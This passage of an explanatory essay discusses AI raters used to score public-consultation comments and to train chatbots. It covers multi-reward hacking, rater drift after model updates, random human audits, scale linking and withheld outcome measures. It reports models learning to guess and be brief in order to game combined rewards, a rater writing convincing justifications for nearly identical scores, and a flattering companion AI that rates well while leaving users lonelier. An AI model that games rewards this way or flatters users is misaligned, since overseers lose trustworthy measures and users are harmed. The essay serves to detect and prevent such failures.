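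A developer might instead add a second reward, such as one for short answers to discourage padding. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can backfire even when both rewards are sensible. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being short. Careful working is correct 70% of the time but never short, so it earns 0.7 on average. A bare guess is always short and is correct 5% of the time, so it earns 1.05 on average, and training will favour it.

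Their remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. Careful working still earns 0.7, but guessing now earns 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. When they trained Qwen3-4B on maths with the two rewards added together, it solved 22% of problems within four attempts. Reducing the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With the remedy, the model solved 58%, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of a model trained only to be correct. The remedy requires one reward that developers can trust, which is easier to find in maths than in advice.

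### Wellbeing and civic quality

None of these experiments trained a model on scores for wellbeing or civic quality. They used maths, programming, medicine, science and general requests, mostly with small models. The size of the declines and the number of training steps before they began probably won't carry over.

But the causes may well carry over. Like the medical rubrics, the online-chat version of the Discourse Quality Index mostly rewards what a comment includes, and it deducts no points for falsehood or length. A writing assistant trained on this index would probably add reasons and compromises to every comment, whether or not they were the resident's own. Wellbeing scores for chatbot replies also don't measure what happens to the person afterwards.

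The biggest difference is that a decline may be harder to see. Wang could compare each maths answer with the right one, and the medical studies had doctors' rubrics. For thoughtfulness, the council might have only a stronger AI rater. If that rater and the one used in training both give fluent prose higher scores, both scores will rise as the assistant's comments become more fluent, and the training will seem to be working. A fall in the stronger rater's score would still be a useful warning, but a rise would not be good evidence that the comments had become more thoughtful.

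Most of the remedies share a limitation. Mahmoud and colleagues' signal from the model tracked scores on the rubric, so it is unlikely to reveal what the rubric omits. Repairing a rubric requires someone or something to recognise a bad answer. The conditional reward could partly help if the assistant earned credit for a constructive tone only when its claims about buses matched the timetable. That would stop it from learning to make false claims politely, but it wouldn't make its comments thoughtful.

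Better measures exist, such as a quiz about the street or a survey of life satisfaction some months later. They are too slow to score 76,800 replies, but the developer could use them to compare a few versions of the chatbot. It could save the chatbot at five points in its training and randomly assign each resident to one version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions on the quiz, it would need about 400 people per version, or 2,000 in all. If the third version did best, the developer should release that one, even if the fifth had the highest training score.

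Effects on life satisfaction would probably be much smaller, because it depends on so much else. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 people per version. Few developers are likely to pay for that, so a chatbot trained on wellbeing scores could become worse for people without anyone finding out.

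## Keeping a rater honest while it is in use

Suppose the city keeps its consultation platform open after the vote about the street. The platform gets 4,000 comments a month about other plans and ranks them all by thoughtfulness score. The validation sample showed how accurate the rater was on the first month's comments. A year later, the topic is school meals, some residents have worked out which comments reach the top of the page, and the model's developer has released a new version. Any of these changes could make the scores wrong without any visible sign on the page.

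The error rates the council measured at the start can become wrong as comments change. In the earlier example, 57% of comments were constructive, and the rater had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75. Suppose comments are now longer, and the rater recognises only 60% of the constructive ones. If 57% are still constructive and the specificity is unchanged, the rater approves 0.60 × 57% + 0.25 × 43%, or about 45%. The old correction turns this into (0.45 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.65, or about 31%, so the council would report a large fall even though the share of constructive comments had not changed.

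Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated this problem with four AI agents whose work a language model graded. Correcting every agent's results with the same error rates left estimated success rates wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and ranked the agents incorrectly in all 250 runs. When people checked a random share of the work, the largest bias was under 0.3 percentage points.

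### Random audits that never stop

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, turn such checks into a continuous process. As each text arrives, a program predicts from the AI raters' scores what a person would say. It then sets a probability of a human audit and draws a random number to decide. In essence, an audited text counts as:

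prediction + (human rating − prediction) ÷ probability of an audit

An unaudited text counts as its prediction. Suppose people would give a comment a 5, and it has a 20% chance of an audit:

| Prediction | Counts as, if audited | Counts as, if not | Average over many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −7 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average is right however inaccurate the rater's predictions are, because the council knows the probability of an audit and the draw doesn't depend on what the human rating would be. A bad rater makes the individual figures vary more, so the council needs more audits for the same precision. If staff picked the comments to check and skipped those where the rater seemed confident, the rater's confident mistakes would go uncorrected.

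The method also lets the council look at the results whenever it likes. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable when checked repeatedly. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of results and checked a 95% interval after each of 3,000 items. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the streams.

Gao and colleagues avoid this with imaginary bets. For each possible value of the average, the program places bets that would be expected to break even if that value were correct. Such bets have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing to 20 times the opening stake. The program rules out a value once the bets against it have grown that much, so there is at least a 95% chance that the remaining range contains the true average at every point.

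Tests of the method on simulated data used three faulty sets of raters. In the first, every rater scored too high. In the second, the correlation between the raters' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. In the third, all the raters misread the same 8% of texts. In each test, the ranges had the promised coverage, and the method still needed fewer human labels than competing methods.

On real data, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate, to within about 5 percentage points either way, how often a model agreed with people about chatbot answers. The best rival needed about 1,100. Across the experiments, the method needed roughly 10% to 25% fewer labels than other methods that allow continuous checking. By the standard formula, with an agreement rate of about 62%, anyone who needed that figure only once, on a date fixed in advance, could get the same precision from about 360 human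 labels and no AI rater.

The program also learns to audit texts more often when their human ratings are hard to predict, which needed about 10% fewer labels than auditing every text at the same rate. Auditing texts on which the AI raters disagreed did markedly worse than auditing at random, probably because raters can agree and all be wrong.

Gao and colleagues assume that the texts keep coming from the same population and that human labels contain no errors. The council can't assume either. It can handle changing texts by estimating each month separately. If it fixes the audit probabilities in advance, the weighted average is unbiased for that month's comments, even if they differ completely from the previous month's. But this approach doesn't provide a guarantee that holds across months.

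### Linking an old scale to a new one

Audits show how far the scores are from human ratings. To compare scores from before and after a change of model, the council also needs anchors, a fixed set of texts that both models score.

Suppose the old model's scores for the anchors average 6.1 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the new model's average 5.6 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Linear linking matches scores that are equally many standard deviations from the average:

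score on old scale = 6.1 + 1.4 × (new score − 5.6) ÷ 1.8

A new score of 7.4 is one standard deviation above the new average, so it corresponds to 6.1 + 1.4 = 7.5 on the old scale. A new score of 3.8 is one standard deviation below, so it corresponds to 4.7. Adding the average difference of 0.5 to both would have given 7.9 and 4.3, which are too far apart.

Such shifts are common and can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Average scores shifted in all five pairs, by 19 to 133 points. Newer models were not always stricter: on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor.

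If a school had switched Sonnet versions, its pupils' writing scores would have dropped sharply, even if their writing hadn't changed. Calibrating each version separately on 100 essays removed the false decline, leaving a typical error of about 7 points. Twenty essays were enough to reliably detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100. One provider withdrew access to an older model during the study, so the council should score its anchors now and save the results.

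### What linking cannot repair

If the old model scored the account of the near miss above the comment about parking and the new model reverses them, no formula based on the new scores will restore the old order. The linked scores can still look fine, because linking matches their average and spread to those of the old scores. If the two models' scores for the anchors correlate at 0.9, linked scores typically differ from the old ones by about 0.6 points. At a correlation of 0.5, they differ by 1.4 points, which is as much as the old scores vary between comments.

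Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found large changes in order when they replaced three open models with their successors. Each pair scored the same machine-learning research proposals:

| Replacement | Average shift (standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% that changed | Increase over rerunning the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 37% | 12 points |
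| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 59% | 14 points |

The last column matters because a noisy rater changes some of its choices even without a new version. For Gemma, the average hardly moved, but the new version scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher. This resembles the wider spread that linking corrects, but a straight-line formula fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores changed.

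Mistral failed in a different way. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each one, so anyone who spot-checked the justifications would have thought the rater was working.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 requests before a new model goes into use, with the questions in this order:

1. If more than half the anchors get the same score, or the model barely separates good anchors from bad ones, don't use it.
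2. If the order changes more than it does when the same model runs twice, rescore the old texts with the new model, or keep the old model.
3. If only the level has moved, link the scales.

They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the rule also gave sensible results for two later pairs of commercial models. The choice of anchors is a weaker point. GPT-5.5's scores were 0.45 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4's on 48 anchors, but 0.73 lower on the larger pool. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchors than on the pool. The council should therefore draw most of its anchors at random from ordinary comments, and add some clearly good and clearly bad cases for the separation check.

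### Did the rater change, or the comments?

Companies sometimes change a model without telling anyone. If the average thoughtfulness score falls from 6.4 to 5.9 in October, the council needs to know whether residents or the rater changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current rater regularly rescore anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already rated. Because the anchors never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the rater.

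Li uses a betting method like the one for audits. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, gave false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. After a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, Li's method detected a changed rater in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to diagnose because it also made the monitored system look worse, but the method correctly attributed the change to the rater in 110 of 120 runs.

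Only the audits of new comments would show that residents have learned to exploit the rater. The rater itself hasn't changed, so its scores for the anchors stay the same while its scores for new comments rise. Auditors may also become stricter or more lenient over time, so the council should mix a few unmarked anchors into the comments the auditors rate each month.

### A measure that nobody optimizes

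The council also needs to measure at least one outcome that it never uses to rank comments, train a chatbot or pay the company that runs the platform. Using a measure for those purposes selects for errors that raise the score, and these accumulate. An unused measure has errors too, but they haven't been selected for. The Chicago census in Campbell's example was trustworthy for much the same reason.

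A suitable measure would be a survey of a random sample of residents six months after each consultation, asking whether they understood the plan and felt that the council had heard them. The council can publish the results and investigate if they get worse. This still creates some pressure, because the platform company will want good results, but much less than paying the company for every extra point would. Changing some of the questions each time would make the survey harder to prepare for.

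How heavily people use a measure matters more than whether they use it at all. If the council picks the best of five chatbot versions by a quiz given to 400 people per version, and the versions are equally good, luck will inflate the winner's result by about 0.06 standard deviations. Training a chatbot on tens of thousands of quiz results could inflate its results much more. Even if the council only uses the quiz to pick a winner, it should use something else to report how good the winner is.

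*AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, by the Substack writer amandango, proposes asking users after each conversation with an AI system how it made them feel, whether they got what they wanted and whether they felt more able to make their own choices. A public dashboard would rank AI products by these answers, to push companies to optimize for wellbeing. Amandango writes that data on people's wellbeing over many years would be ideal but is hard to get, and does not propose collecting it.

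These questions are much better than counting clicks, and asking several makes it harder to raise one score at the expense of the rest. But an AI companion that flatters a lonely user could score well on all of them every evening and still leave him lonelier after a few months. The dashboard can't reveal this if companies optimize for every question on it. It could be paired with a yearly survey of a random sample of each product's current and former users. Their answers would not affect the ranking. If a product's daily ratings rose while its users' life satisfaction fell behind that of similar people, that would be a reason to distrust the ratings.

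### Publishing the rubric

A resident who can read the rubric can argue that her score of 3 was a mistake, or that the rubric should count questions. She can also use the rubric to have a chatbot write text that will score well on it.

Keeping a rubric secret makes it harder to game, but people can still infer it from its results. A campaign group could do this by comparing a few hundred high- and low-ranked comments, much as AutoGEO did with web pages, while a resident who comments once a year could not. Secrecy would then mostly disadvantage honest newcomers, some of whom would guess wrongly what the rubric rewards, like the care-home applicant who hid her warmth.

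The case for publishing is stronger for scores that decide whose opinion gets read than for spam filters, where senders adapt quickly and few honest people need to know the exact rule. The council should publish the rubric, the name of the model and the audit results, and provide a way to appeal to a person. It should keep the anchors and the next survey's questions secret, as a school publishes its syllabus but not the exam. It shouldn't offer instant scores for drafts, because anyone could then revise by trial and error until their score rose.

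A published rubric also shows which criteria are easy to fake. A chatbot can easily meet "gives a reason", but to meet "cites a document in the public file that supports the claim" it needs a real document, which the council can check.

### Signs that the scores are failing

The clearest sign of bias is that scores rise while the withheld measure stays flat. If the average score goes from 6.1 to 6.9 in a year and surveyed residents understand the plans no better, the extra 0.8 points are probably bias. But the survey has to be large enough to support that conclusion. With 400 people each year, it could easily miss an improvement of 0.14 standard deviations.

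Another sign is that the texts become more alike, as the answers did in some of the training experiments. The council could track how similar pairs of comments are, or how many open with the same phrase. Comments may also converge because residents use the same chatbot for spelling, or because most of them have come to support the same compromise. Checking whether letters and emails to the council, which nobody ranks, have also become more alike would help to distinguish these causes from writing for the rater.

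The rater and the auditors may also disagree most about the top-scoring comments. Some of this is normal, since any imperfect rater tends to overrate the comments it scores highest. In the first section's example, the rater overrated comments that scored two points above average by 0.4 points at first, and by 1.6 points after writers learned to pad. The average error over all comments was zero both times, so the council would miss the change unless it checked the top-scoring comments separately. Of 400 comments audited at random, about 40 would come from the top tenth, which is enough to notice a change that large. To catch a smaller one, the council should audit high-scoring comments at a higher rate and reduce their weight in the monthly average to compensate.
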